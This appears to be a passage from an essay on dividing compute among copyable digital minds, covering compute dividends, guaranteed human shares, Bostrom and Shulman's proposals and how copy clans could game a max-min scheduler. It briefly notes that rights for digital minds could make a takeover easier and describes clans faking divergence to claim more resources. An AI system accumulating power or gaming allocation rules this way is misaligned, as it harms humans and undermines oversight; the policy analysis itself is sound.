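A government could tax compute directly by taking a fraction of every owner's processor time and sharing it out. Like the contracts discussed earlier, this dividend would have to be a share of the total rather than a fixed amount.

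The choice of unit determines what the dividend does. In the opening example, a tax of 10% collects 100 of the 1,000 units.

| | Before the tax | Dividend per head | Dividend per clan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clan of 600, in total | 600 | 600 | 540 |
| Each copy in the clan | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Each unrelated mind | 1 | 1 | 1.15 |
| Herfindahl index by clan | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

A dividend paid per head changes nothing, because a clan of copies gets back exactly what it pays in. A dividend paid per clan reduces concentration, but it gives 1,000 otherwise equal minds unequal shares. The earlier finding that a modest wealth tax could cancel the effect of immortality assumed equal payments to each holder, so it applies only if a large holder can't register its copies as separate holders.

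Recipients would also need permission to sell their processor time, since biological humans can't use it to think. Large owners could then buy it back. Their payments would still spread wealth, but the dividend might not spread control of the machines.

History gives some idea of when such a tax might pass. According to *Em Redistribution*, big rises in top income tax rates over the past two centuries have mostly followed wars in which more than 2% of the population served. The top American rate, for example, went from 15% to 67% in 1917. Hanson takes this as weak evidence that redistribution among emulations may depend on how often they fight large, expensive wars. Even then, he expects it to target differences in average income rather than in clan size.

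### Guaranteed minimum shares

A guaranteed minimum would protect people from destitution, however unequally everything else was divided. But if every new mind is entitled to it, anyone content to live on the minimum can keep making copies of themselves at public expense.

Suppose a government shares $20 trillion a year equally among a billion humans, so that each receives $20,000 and needs $15,000 to live. If digital minds also qualify and cost $10,000 a year to run, copying them remains profitable until there are two billion recipients and the income has fallen to $10,000, which is enough for a digital mind but not for a human. If cheaper hardware cut the cost of running a mind to $100 a year, the income could fall to $100, shared among 200 billion recipients. Adjusting payments for need would not necessarily save the humans. Shulman and Bostrom note that a fund aiming for equal benefits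 might buy a digital mind a year of life rather than a human a day.

Reserving a share for a closed group avoids the dilution. Bostrom and Shulman suggest several minimums, with decreasing confidence: everybody should have access to at least a fantastically good life, each person should receive at least one quadrillionth of the accessible universe's resources, and existing humanity should control a significant fraction, such as 10%. For eight billion people, the quadrillionths add up to 0.0008% of the total, so the 10% share is 12,500 times larger.

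They argue for a compromise because humans could live extremely well on a tiny share of such vast resources. To a total utilitarian, giving 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans would be about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. To ordinary humans, it might be more than 90% as good as keeping everything. Each side would therefore give up little by agreeing to the compromise in advance, compared with the risk of getting nothing.

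The harder problem is keeping the agreement once humans are a tiny minority. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that theories of justice such as John Rawls's assume that people have roughly equal power and need one another's cooperation. A mind that can copy itself and live indefinitely may not need anything from humans. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that such minds could still be persons with valid claims, even without feelings, but that giving them human rights unchanged would not work.

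Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to preserve the human share. They recognise that this resembles engineering a population to consent to its own disadvantage, and ask whether privileges for humans would be like a doctrine of racial supremacy. One of their replies is that anyone designing a mind must give it some preferences, so there may be no neutral option. That reply doesn't work for emulations, which already have the preferences of the people they came from.

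Some protections, such as the right not to be tortured, can be given to a thousand copies without leaving less for others. Forethought also sees a case for letting digital people own property, make contracts and sue. Perhaps they should also have a right to leave some conditions permanently, so that nobody could restart a saved copy that had objected. Property rights are riskier because they could let digital minds accumulate power legally, and Forethought warns that some rights could make a takeover easier.

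### A scheduler's rule and the splitting problem

Max-min fairness is a standard rule in computer science for dividing a machine among users who want different amounts. The scheduler raises everyone's share equally until somebody has all they asked for, then divides what is left among the others in the same way. When nothing is left, a user who wants more can get it only by taking from someone whose share is no larger than their own.

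Suppose a machine has 100 units and four claimants want 2, 8, 30 and 200. An equal split would be 25 each, which is more than enough for the first two. They take 2 and 8, leaving 90 units, or 45 each for the other two. The third takes 30 and the fourth gets the remaining 60.

The largest claimant can get much more by splitting into 200 copies that want one unit each. The scheduler then has 203 claimants and gives each 100/203, or about 0.49 units.

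| Demand | Share with four claimants | Share after the largest splits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.49 |
| 30 | 30 | 0.49 |
| 200 | 60 | 98.5 in total |

The others could respond by splitting into one-unit copies too. Their shares would then recover to 0.8, 3.3 and 12.5, and the largest would still have 83.3. All this splitting would also waste hardware, because every copy needs its own memory.

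Counting all 200 copies as one claimant restores the original division, but the scheduler would need records of which minds are related, and nobody keeps them now. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that a corporation must register a new subsidiary, while an AI agent can create further agents without registering them or recording the authority they act under. Even if the register were complete, a clan could defraud it by altering its copies until they passed as unrelated. A participant in *Ideas wanted* thought any test based on how far copies had diverged would be too easy to cheat.

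Reliable records would solve the scheduler's problem but not the moral one. If the 200 copies count as one claimant, they share 60 units, so each gets 0.3 of the unit it needs to run at normal speed. This may be fair on the day they split, when they all remember choosing it. But after 20 years of separate work and friendships, each would have good reason to call itself a separate person, and it would still be running at less than a third of normal speed because of a decision made before it existed separately.

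Giving copies partial claims helps little. If each had half a full claim, the clan would still get about 97 units, and with a twentieth of a claim each it would get about 82. The copies so outnumber everyone else that any claim large enough to matter much to each copy would give the clan most of the machine.

The shared-goals test of Arbel and colleagues suggests that, in principle, copies that still act as one should share one claim, and copies with separate aims should each have their own. But a clan would gain 38.5 units by pretending that its members had separate aims. A limit imposed before the split would avoid the need to judge whether their aims were really separate, and would not leave 200 existing people short of compute. It would have to cover every computer that could run a mind.
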